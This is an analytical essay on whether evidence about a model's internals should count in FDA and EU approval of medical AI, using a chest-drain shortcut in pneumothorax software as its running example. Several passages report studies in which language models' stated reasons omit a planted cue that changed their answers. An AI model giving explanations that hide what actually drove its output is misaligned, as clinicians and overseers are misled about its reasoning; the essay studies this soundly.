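# Whether mechanistic explanations should count as evidence in medical AI approval

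## What approval of a medical AI system decides, and the kinds of explanation on offer

Medical AI systems are software products that use a trained model to help detect, diagnose or manage disease. Most of those on the US market help radiologists read X-rays and scans. Before selling one, a maker usually needs permission from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators grant permission mainly on evidence of how well the product performs. They seldom ask how the model arrives at its outputs, and for most neural networks nobody could fully explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these networks work, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. Researchers have begun to narrow this gap, which raises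 the question of whether findings about a model's internals should count when a regulator decides on a product, when a hospital monitors it, and when a court assigns blame for harm.

### What the decision settles

An approval covers one named product and one stated use. In the United States, the legal test is a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains this test for reviewers and companies. FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness when the product is used as labeled. Only "valid scientific evidence" can establish either one, and a merely theoretical risk or benefit does not normally count. FDA formally "approves" only the riskiest devices. Most AI products reach the market by 510(k) clearance, in which FDA finds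 a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but people commonly call both decisions approval.

In July, FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI, a program from the Texas company Neurocareai that checks adult chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). It marks each X-ray "critical" or "routine" so that specialists can read the urgent ones first. Under the stated use, the program does not highlight any part of the image, a specialist still reads every X-ray, and nobody is to base a clinical decision on the mark alone. These limits affect how its risks are weighed, because an X-ray with a missed collapsed lung stays in the ordinary queue and the likely harm is delay.

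The published case for clearance barely relied on how the program recognizes a collapsed lung. In its summary, Neurocareai compares the product with an older one, mentions "assumed differences in the algorithmic components", and uses test results to show that these differences do not matter. The Korean company VUNO made the same argument for a competing product that FDA (2024) cleared. It named the type of network, acknowledged that the algorithm might differ in minor ways from its predecessor's, and said that a performance test had verified the accuracy of the output. Both companies relied on outcome validation, which means testing a system by its results without regard to how it produces them.

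Public summaries also leave out other information. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), a review of summaries from 2021 to 2025, looked for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including explainability. It found no evidence on any of them in 24.7 percent of the summaries, and no summary covered all six. FDA reviewers see fuller files than the public does, so these figures measure public disclosure better than they measure the FDA's review.

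However, US law also allows FDA to consider evidence other than patient outcomes. FDA notes in the 2019 guidance that for some implants, the best long-term evidence comes from engineering tests that push the device to failure. Such tests can influence a decision independently of the clinical findings.

### Measures of accuracy

Neurocareai tested CXRDetectAI on 839 chest X-rays for which three radiologists had settled the correct answer. The company published percentages for pneumothorax, from which these counts follow:

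| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 185 | 5 | 190 |
| No collapsed lung | 21 | 628 | 649 |

Sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the software flags, was 97.4 percent (185 of 190). Specificity, the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged, was 96.8 percent (628 of 649). The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common the condition is. In this test set, where 23 percent of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, 185 of 206 flags were right. In a hospital where 2 percent of X-rays show one, the same software would raise about 51 flags per thousand X-rays, and about 19 would be right.

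Such software typically computes a score for each image and flags images that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. CXRDetectAI achieved an AUROC of 0.979.

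External validation means testing a model on patients from sites that supplied none of its training data. The maker of SmartChest, another pneumothorax product in FDA's records, trained it on 9,560 images from four French institutions, then tested it for pneumothorax on 300 cases from the United States and reported an AUROC of 0.989, a sensitivity of 92.7 percent and a specificity of 97.3 percent. Such a result makes it unlikely that the model depends on some peculiarity of the French hospitals, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't depend on incidental features common to hospitals everywhere.

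### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by passing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let out the trapped air. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray. Many archived X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, so a model trained on them can score well by recognizing the tube. Researchers call the tube a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains as shortcuts, along with pen marks in photographs of skin lesions. The drain example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), in which Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found that a model performed markedly worse on patients without a drain.

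Suppose a company asks FDA to clear a program that flags collapsed lungs for early reading. Four in five of the positive test X-rays show a drain, which means the patient is already being treated. The program catches 98 percent of those cases and 60 percent of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60, or 90.4 percent. That would beat the 80 percent bar that Neurocareai set for its own product, although the program misses two in five untreated patients. Early reading matters most for these patients, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated. External validation might not expose the fault, because other hospitals use drains too.

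Published figures for a real product only partly settle the matter. Neurocareai's results for X-rays with visible medical devices imply that such devices appeared in 134 of the 190 positive images and 87 of the 649 negative ones. By subtraction, CXRDetectAI caught 53 of the 56 collapsed lungs on X-rays without visible devices. That is reassuring, but 56 is a small number and the company did not report chest drains separately. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports false positives from a commercial Annalise-AI model, which flagged some patients whose collapsed lung had already resolved, apparently because of other findings on the X-ray.

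### Four things called explanation

A reviewer who suspects the drain might ask the company to explain the program's flags. The company could offer any of four different kinds of explanation.

A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has given its output. In radiology it is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that the method scores as most important, which are claimed to have driven the output. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests these maps in three ways. The map should overlap the diseased area better than it overlaps shifted or random boxes, it should match outlines drawn by radiologists, and covering the highlighted patches should change the output. Every medical vision-language model in the study (a model that handles both images and text) failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.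 Only the covering test directly measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. For the drain-reading program, a faithful map would highlight the drain and score badly on overlap, while a map that highlighted the edge of the lung would score well despite misrepresenting what the program used.

An interpretable model needs no second method to explain it, because its builders constrain it so that a person can read its reasoning directly. A small decision tree is the standard example. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical comparison of ways to deal with opaque medical models, Grote (2023) doubts that such simple designs are feasible in medicine and puts more hope in neural networks with readable components, such as one for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Presenting a model as interpretable is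 a stronger claim than presenting a heat map, because it means that a person can read the computation itself. The claim is false if changing the readable part leaves the output unchanged, or if a component does not mean what its label suggests. For example, a part labelled "lung edge" might stop responding when someone erases the chest drain from the image.

Mechanistic evidence concerns which internal parts of a model cause its outputs, and obtaining it requires intervening on the model. It comes from the field of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. They class the field as post-hoc because the analysis follows training, but they separate methods that only observe a network from methods that alter it. The chest drain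 example shows why this distinction matters. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports confidence readings from successive stages of a chest X-ray model. At the late stages, among patients without a collapsed lung, the readings were higher for those with a drain than for those without one. The pattern suggests that the model uses the drain as a shortcut, but observation alone cannot show that its output depends on the drain. To test this, an experimenter would have to disable the internal feature that tracks drains and see whether scores fall for patients with drains and hold steady for those without.

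Even then the experiment needs a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) separates four findings that people often confuse: that information is present in a network, that a few components account for an effect, that altering something inside changes the output, and that the model uses this particular information. In the experiment with the largest effect, a sham intervention fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the real one's effect. Disabling any part of a network may change its output, so a claim about the drain fails if a matched intervention unrelated to drains changes the output about as much.

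A model that produces language can also state its reasons in words, for instance that a line at the edge of the lung suggests a collapse. Such an explanation implies that the stated reasons produced the answer. One way to test this is to plant a known cause and check whether the model mentions it. Eftekharizadeh took non-medical multiple-choice questions and added a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. In three small language models, this raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. But the explanations gave the sentence as a reason in at most 1.8 percent of cases for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4 percent for the fourth.

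Experimenters can also edit a model's stated reasons and see whether its answer changes to match. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, edited one clinical detail at a time in the written reasoning of two medical vision-language models. When they presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med gave the answer the edit implied in 33.3 percent of eligible cases. When they inserted the same text as the model's own preceding words, it did so in 73.5 percent. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9 and 61.6 percent. Written reasoning thus often influences these models' answers, but a reader cannot count on it in a given case. Both models followed edits of left and right least reliably, which is a serious weakness when a clinician must decide which side of the chest to drain.

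### Two meanings of "mechanism"

In medicine, a mechanism usually belongs to a disease or a treatment. For example, a lung collapses when air enters the space between it and the chest wall. The mechanism of an algorithm is the chain of computation that leads from pixels to a flag. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace both uses to the general idea of parts whose organized operations produce a phenomenon. But knowing one mechanism does not reveal the other, so even a complete account of the drain-reading program's algorithm would not explain why lungs collapse.

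Company filings can make these kinds of explanation hard to tell apart. Neurocareai calls some of CXRDetectAI's weaker results "mechanistically explained". The program raised more false alarms for fluid around the lung on Fujifilm X-rays (specificity 81.0 percent), which the company attributes to the way those machines render the image. It notes that detection of collapsed lungs on Fujifilm images held up. The company supports this hypothesis about image formation by comparing outcomes, and reports no test of the model's internal parts.

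The philosopher Alex London, whose view Grote discusses, argues against asking for explanations at all. He points out that doctors use drugs that trials have shown to work, even when nobody fully understands their mechanisms, and he would hold AI to the same standard. Grote objects that people often expect a drug's effects to carry over to new settings, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city if the equipment or patients differ. This is a good objection, but it supports testing at more hospitals as much as it supports looking inside the model.

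### Who has to use the explanation

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. A reviewer at a regulator decides whether to approve a product for all its future patients, and needs a finding that a colleague would also reach from the same material. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) defines an audit by this standard and argues that accounts of a model's circuits (the connected parts that carry out a task) do not yet meet it, because they change when analysts choose different but defensible methods.

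A clinician deciding whether to overrule the software has one patient and little time, so a heat map is more suitable than a circuit diagram, although Grote warns that a heat map shows where to look but not what to see there. Knowing a model's internals also does not automatically help anyone fix its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes mechanistic methods that failed to correct a language model's errors despite near-perfect internal representations, and recommends that regulators ask for evidence that such tools help people detect and correct errors.

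A hospital's monitoring team follows thousands of X-rays and needs a measure that shifts when something changes, such as the share of flagged X-rays in which the drain feature is active. A court considers one past case and must decide whether the shortcut caused that miss, and perhaps whether the maker should have known about the shortcut. The experiment that disables the drain feature could therefore be very useful to the reviewer, be no help to the clinician at the screen, and give the court only an average effect to start from.

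### Four possible answers

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes regulators as specifying what transparency must achieve but not which methods to use, so current rules leave room for choice. A regulator reviewing the pneumothorax program could require mechanistic evidence and refuse clearance until the company shows which internal parts produce a flag. It could accept such evidence as support and consider it alongside the test results. It could let the evidence replace some outcome data, so that a company that had shown its program ignores drains could test it on fewer untreated patients. Or it could ignore the evidence and decide on outcomes alone.

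There is a reasonable case for ignoring internal evidence. Separate results for patients with and without a drain would expose the fault in the example without examining the model's internals, and they would measure what matters to patients. But someone must first think to separate patients by drain. In the work of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist noticed the drains while reviewing the model's errors. Internal evidence would deserve to count if it revealed shortcuts that nobody had listed, or predicted failures in kinds of patients missing from the test set.

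Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions cannot show that a device is safe, but FDA may consider them in identifying a device whose safety is questionable. By the same logic, internal evidence too weak to help clear the pneumothorax program might still give a reviewer reason to ask for the results on patients without a drain.

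## What the US regulator asks for

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, including evidence about a model's internals, to show FDA that its device is safe and effective. But FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence" when it decides whether there is reasonable assurance of safety or effectiveness. Whether mechanistic evidence can count toward approval therefore depends first on what that term covers.

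### Whether "valid scientific evidence" covers a model's internals

The regulation defines "valid scientific evidence" mainly by example, listing well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, objective trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. An experiment that disables the feature a pneumothorax program uses to track chest drains has controls, but it compares versions of a network rather than groups of patients, so it does not clearly fit any of these examples. For safety, though, the regulation includes nonclinical laboratory studies among the evidence FDA may require, and an experiment on a network is a kind of laboratory study. FDA must also consider a device's reliability, and a shortcut is a reliability problem because the program works only as long as the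 incidental feature accompanies the disease.

The rules on evidence of effectiveness are stricter. Under the regulation, a device is effective if it gives "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for, and proof should come mainly from well-controlled investigations. However, the U.S. Code (2010) lets FDA accept other valid scientific evidence if it is sufficient and if qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the device will have the effect its maker claims. This wording was unchanged in January 2026.

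If a company proved that its program ignores chest drains, an expert could conclude that one cause of failure is absent, but not that the program finds collapsed lungs, since it could still miss half its cases. Under the current wording, mechanistic evidence could support a finding of effectiveness but could hardly justify one on its own.

The regulation also excludes reports that lack enough detail for scientific evaluation. A heat map with a paragraph of interpretation would not give a reviewer enough detail to evaluate the claim about drains. The reviewer would need to know how the company located and disabled the drain feature, which X-rays it used, and how a matched control intervention affected the same scores.

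### Three routes to market

FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk), and the class largely determines how a device gets to market. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A class II device usually needs only 510(k) clearance, which rests on a comparison with an older product. A device with no older counterpart falls into class III by default, but its maker can file a De Novo request asking FDA to place it in a lower class. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and later makers can compare their products with the first one.

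The American Hospital Association counted more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices authorized by FDA, most of them in the preceding three years, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. That total covers all three routes, but the great majority of the devices came through 510(k) and only a handful through premarket approval.

If a new product in a 510(k) review uses different technology from the older product it is compared with, its maker must show that it is as safe and effective and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. This is why Neurocareai and VUNO addressed possible differences in their algorithms with test results. The law also limits FDA to requesting information it needs for the comparison, and requires the agency to consider the least burdensome way of getting that information.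 A reviewer who wanted an experiment on the network's internals would have to explain why separate accuracy figures for patients without a drain would not be enough.

The comparison alone would not reveal a shortcut that both programs use. If the older program relied on drains, a newer one that also relied on them could perform just as well on a similar set of X-rays.

De Novo decisions let FDA set requirements for a whole type of product. In June, FDA (2026) issued an order placing one type of radiology software in class II. The software uses machine learning to take measurements from images. The name of the type includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker carry out listed updates without a new application. The classification had applied since February 2023, more than three years before the order was published.

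Another De Novo product, BioTraceIO Lite, helps doctors judge how much liver tissue a heat treatment has destroyed. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2052*, this type of product is in class II because its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and general and special controls can mitigate those risks. FDA's *Product Classification* describes the type's "technical method" only as analyzing medical images to predict the treated zone. That description covers only the input and output, so it would fit either a neural network or a simple formula.

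### What special controls require in radiology

Special controls, the requirements FDA attaches to a type of class II device, come closer to covering how the model works internally. Section 892.2080 of the device regulations covers software that sorts images for early reading, such as CXRDetectAI. It requires a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs and outputs, "each major component or block", its limitations and how it relates to patient care. Section 892.2060, which covers software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion looks cancerous, has nearly the same requirement.

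The maker of the drain-reading program could satisfy much of this with a diagram showing a block that resizes the X-ray, a neural network that turns the pixels into a score, and a threshold that turns the score into a flag. The diagram would be accurate, but it would not reveal the program's reliance on drains, because that shortcut lies in the network's learned weights, which the diagram does not show. The duty to list limitations would cover the shortcut only if the company had already found it.

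The same sections ask for much more by way of performance testing:

| | Sorting images for early reading (892.2080) | Characterizing suspicious lesions (892.2060) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the algorithm | Inputs, outputs, major components, limitations, bearing on care | Inputs, outputs, major components, limitations |
| Main result to show | Effective triage, such as shorter time to reading | Better performance by radiologists who use the software |
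| Testing the software alone | Required | Required |
| Results for subgroups | Enough cases to estimate performance in each important group | Enough cases to estimate performance in each important group |
| Testing which internal parts cause the output | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The subgroup requirement is the most relevant to shortcuts. Both sections define the important groups partly by "clinically relevant confounders" and require enough cases to give a performance estimate and a confidence interval for each group. A chest drain is clearly such a confounder, so FDA already has a legal basis for requesting results on patients without one.

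Such a request could be informative even with few patients. CXRDetectAI caught 53 of 56 collapsed lungs on X-rays without visible medical devices. The 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity in this group, calculated by the standard Wilson method, runs from about 85 to 98 percent, entirely above the company's 80 percent bar. If the imaginary drain-reading program were tested on a set of the same size, with 190 collapsed lungs, one in five, or 38, would be untreated, and the program would catch about 23 of them. Its interval would run from about 45 to 74 percent, entirely below the bar. Even 38 patients would therefore be enough to reveal the fault, provided that someone had separated them from the rest.

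The regulations do not specify how a company should find out which confounders matter to its model. Internal evidence could help. If an analyst found a feature that responded to drains, or to something nobody had thought of, the company could define a subgroup by it and test the program on that subgroup.

### The 2025 draft guidance and black boxes

FDA's broadest guidance on what submissions for AI devices should contain is still a draft. In announcing *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency said it would explain its thinking on transparency and bias, including evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly. The announcement does not mention explainability. The agency invited comments on what makers should tell users, with an example of a model card (a short standardized summary of a model),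 and on whether the recommended documentation is adequate for newer technology such as generative AI.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers describe each model's inputs, outputs, architecture and features. This kind of transparency means giving people relevant information about a product, and a maker can provide all of it even if nobody understands how the network reasons.

The final version will not bind companies either, because they may use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA had not finished it by October 2026 and has made it a top priority for fiscal 2027. Two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, want it to fit more closely with FDA's other guidance on AI devices. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that industry critics also object that the draft focuses on complex AI devices and neglects simpler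 ones.

FDA has not demanded explainability in writing, although some consultants tell device makers that it now does. Its officials have differed in public about models that nobody can explain. According to Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*, officials from the centers for drugs and biologics thought such models could be acceptable, although they considered transparency important. Hilary Marston, FDA's chief medical officer, saw a possible problem because reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application.

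The officials open to black-box models were not from the device center, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about devices. Marston's concern is also partly separate from explanation, because a reviewer with access to a model and its test data could rerun the test and check the reported accuracy without understanding the model. To check a mechanistic claim, the reviewer would also need access to the model's internal activations and the means to alter them. If FDA wants to redo analyses, mechanistic evidence will add to what it must be able to redo.

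### Where a reviewable basis changes a product's legal status

FDA's authority over decision-support software can depend partly on whether the software explains its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must display or analyze medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them. It also must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.

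The condition about images excludes most radiology software from the exemption. The pneumothorax program analyzes X-rays, so it would be regulated even if it explained its flags faithfully. A program that reads a patient's allergies and laboratory results and recommends an antibiotic might be exempt if it showed the doctor those facts and the treatment guideline it had applied.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to give a list of options, rather than one specific recommendation, to qualify. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions, including that the professional can review the basis for the recommendation.

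The "basis" of a recommendation is easy to confuse with the model's mechanism. A doctor can check whether the patient's allergies are recorded correctly and whether the guideline supports the antibiotic without learning how the software chose it. A map of the software's internal circuits would help little with this check. The review can protect the patient even if the stated reasons did not produce the recommendation, because a doctor who finds those reasons sound has independent grounds to act on the recommendation.

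But that protection can fail if the software leaves out something that influenced its recommendation. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, language models changed their answers after reading a planted remark and seldom mentioned it. If an antibiotic program did the same, a doctor would see a plausible medical argument and not learn that an irrelevant sentence in the chart had changed the recommendation. A doctor who knew the field well might still reject a bad recommendation, but the explanation would not reveal the problem. The exemption therefore encourages companies to give reasons that a clinician can check, but gives them little incentive to prove that those reasons reflect how the software reached its recommendation.

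### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

FDA has begun to consider how to evaluate products built on generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. In August, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and opened it to public comment. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether existing law would permit the approaches it describes. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions and has long lobbied for some of the paper's ideas, gives a detailed account in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

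The FDA would assess the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from only providing information, to directing a person to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on this second axis and advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, although both only provide information. Similarly, software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

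Whether users can check a product's output can affect where it falls on the grid. The law firm WSGR points out that FDA recognizes that even software that gives no direction may present significant risk if its users cannot independently judge whether the output is correct. A clinician may be able to do this without an explanation. A radiologist, for example, can look for a collapsed lung on the X-ray, whereas a patient usually cannot.

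For evaluation before marketing, FDA is considering a method inspired by how hospitals and licensing bodies assess doctors. No examiner tests a doctor on every case he or she might meet, and no company can test a chatbot on every sentence a patient might type. The method would therefore sample abilities, starting with standardized tests outside the clinic. FDA calls this benchmarking and proposes ten elements, from which a company would take those relevant to its product:

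| Group | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger | Prompt advice to seek emergency care, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Use of current guidelines and attention to drug interactions |
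| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and no premature diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Correct doses by weight and kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording suited to the user that does not encourage undue trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Consistent performance when questions are repeated, reworded or reordered |
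| Generalizability | Subgroups | Performance across dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic ability | Acting with tools | Recognition of tool errors, and a human check before irreversible steps |

As Innolitics describes the elements, each would measure the behavior of the finished product, and none concerns a model's internal mechanism. Even the element on uncertainty compares the confidence the product expresses with what is actually known.

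Some of these tests could still catch shortcuts. A tester who rewords a question or reorders the facts is intervening on the input. If an irrelevant change alters the advice, the tester learns, without examining the model's internals, that the product depends on something it should ignore. Like subgroup testing in radiology, this method reveals a dependency only if someone thinks to vary the relevant feature. A long medical record has many more features to vary than an X-ray with or without a drain.

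Benchmarks may not predict performance in a clinic, so FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches, in rising order of rigor and patient exposure. A company could run the product on past patients' data, run it alongside real care with its output hidden, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. FDA would not require a prospective study for every product. Where a question has no single right answer, FDA might compare the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. FDA has asked commenters how companies should decide how many cases to include.

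FDA would require whoever judges the answers to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, even when the judge is a language model. An explanation of a model's internals would deserve at least the same precaution, since analysts using different defensible methods can reach different explanations. Independence would be harder to arrange in this case, because an outside analyst needs access to the model and not just its answers.

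### Who could supply evidence about a foundation model

Many of these products will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company developed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such models may control when a product refuses a request and which version is running, while the device maker may have limited access to proprietary information about them. A maker that can only send text to the model and receive text back cannot disable an internal feature and observe the effect.

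FDA has asked whether a voluntary master file could narrow this gap. The model's developer would give FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, benchmark results for subgroups, safeguards, and commitments to announce updates. The list does not include experiments on internal features, although the file would suit them because the developer, unlike the device maker, has the access needed to run them.

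FDA itself recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Even if they disclosed it, a finding about the foundation model might not hold for the medical product. WSGR notes that instructions, retrieved documents, safeguards and the user interface all affect how the product performs. For instance, a developer might show that its model represents drug allergies correctly, while the device maker's software fails to pass the allergy list to the model. FDA would therefore evaluate the finished product, and the maker would still have to prove that it works.

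A maker can also limit how much the language model decides. Innolitics describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. With this design, a reviewer can read the rules that produce the medical decision without studying the language model's internals, and can separately test the conversational part for errors in what it passes on. MedTech Dive, however, reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether a conversational layer counts.

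### What commenters dispute

FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports a grid of this kind but finds no consistent basis for placing a product on it. Two companies might describe similar products differently, and a small difference in wording could greatly change the regulatory burden. The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It would instead consider how the software's output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person checks the output first.

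The Chamber's other main objection is to a general finding of competence, which it says would suggest human-like ability. It argues that FDA should instead judge performance on the specific tasks a product is meant to do. The warning is fair, because a doctor who passes an examination has shown knowledge that usually carries over to related cases, and nobody can assume the same of a language model. Evidence about mechanisms could in principle show whether a model handles related cases by the same internal process, but the Chamber asks instead for more closely targeted outcome validation.

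In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, doubts that the proposed method is new. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. In her view, FDA has neglected the earlier step of specifying what the product should do. Companies derive their pass marks from that specification, and FDA's paper does not explain how to write one for software whose outputs vary. This omission would also hamper a mechanistic test, because an analyst who finds that a feature influences the output still needs a specification to tell whether it should.

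Commenters have also disagreed about whether FDA needs new powers. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an earlier consultation in which AdvaMed argued that FDA could already regulate generative AI adequately before and after marketing, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways. FDA may not settle the matter soon. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but issued key guidance only years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through individual decisions, and authorized the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly provided for them. FDA could come to accept mechanistic evidence in the same way, starting with one company's file that a reviewer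 found persuasive.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is especially strong for tests of internal mechanism, because a hospital can measure how often a device errs on its own patients but usually cannot access the model's weights. However, a developer that rents its model from another company may be no better able to run these tests than the hospital.

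## What European, British and other rules ask for

In the European Union, the maker of a riskier medical device hires a notified body to check it, rather than applying to a central agency like FDA. A notified body is an organization that a national authority has designated for this work. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union. Two laws determine what the maker must show. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which according to the European Parliament has applied since May 2021, covers safety and clinical benefit. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements that people be able to interpret an AI system's output and oversee its use, but its main duties for medical devices do not begin until August 2028.

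### How a maker proves clinical benefit

The MDR defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, expressed in a measurable outcome that matters to patients. Outcomes related to diagnosis and improvements in how doctors manage patients both count, so the maker of a triage program could claim that radiologists read urgent X-rays sooner. The maker supports its claim with a clinical evaluation, in which it plans what evidence the claim needs, collects data from publications, similar devices and its own studies, and judges their quality. It updates the evaluation after the device goes on sale. The maker itself proposes how much clinical evidence is enough and has to justify the amount.

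In 2020, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, explained how to do this for software. The maker should show that the kind of output the software gives is linked to the patient's condition, that the software produces it accurately and reliably, and that it is clinically useful for the intended patients. The imaginary program that recognizes chest drains could meet all three requirements if most of the positive test X-rays showed a drain.

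A notified body might not examine this program's technical documentation. Software that informs diagnosis usually falls in class IIa or higher, so a notified body is involved. But for many devices in classes IIa and IIb, it examines the documentation of only representative products.

The MDR does not require anyone to be able to explain a software output. Its provisions on software concern repeatability, reliability, performance and sound development practice. The closest requirement is that the maker's technical documentation describe the device's principles of operation and its "mode of action, scientifically demonstrated if necessary". For the pneumothorax program, a maker would probably write that a neural network trained on labeled X-rays produces a score. The wording does not prevent a notified body from asking for more, so it could support a request for mechanistic evidence if there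 were a specific reason to doubt what the network responds to.

The MDR also lets a manufacturer rely on nonclinical tests alone, including bench tests, if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate. The justification must take into account the device's risks, its interaction with the body, its intended performance and the manufacturer's claims. An experiment on a network's internal features might qualify as a bench test, so this exception is probably the closest European law comes to letting mechanistic evidence replace outcome data. But a manufacturer that claims its device detects collapsed lungs would find it very hard to argue that data from patients with collapsed lungs are inappropriate.

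### What "interpret" means in Article 13

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide for device makers, most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. In medicine, the deployers are mostly hospitals and their clinicians. The Act does not define "interpret", which can be read in at least two ways.

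On a narrow reading of the Act, a radiologist can interpret a "critical" mark if the instructions explain what it means and how often it is right. A maker can supply that information from outcome validation alone. On a broader reading, the radiologist should also be able to tell why the program flagged a particular X-ray. The Act's preamble favors the broader reading, because one of its stated aims is for deployers to understand how a system works. A preamble can guide a court's interpretation, but it cannot create a duty by itself.

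Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a maker whose product offers no explanations could argue that this requirement does not apply.

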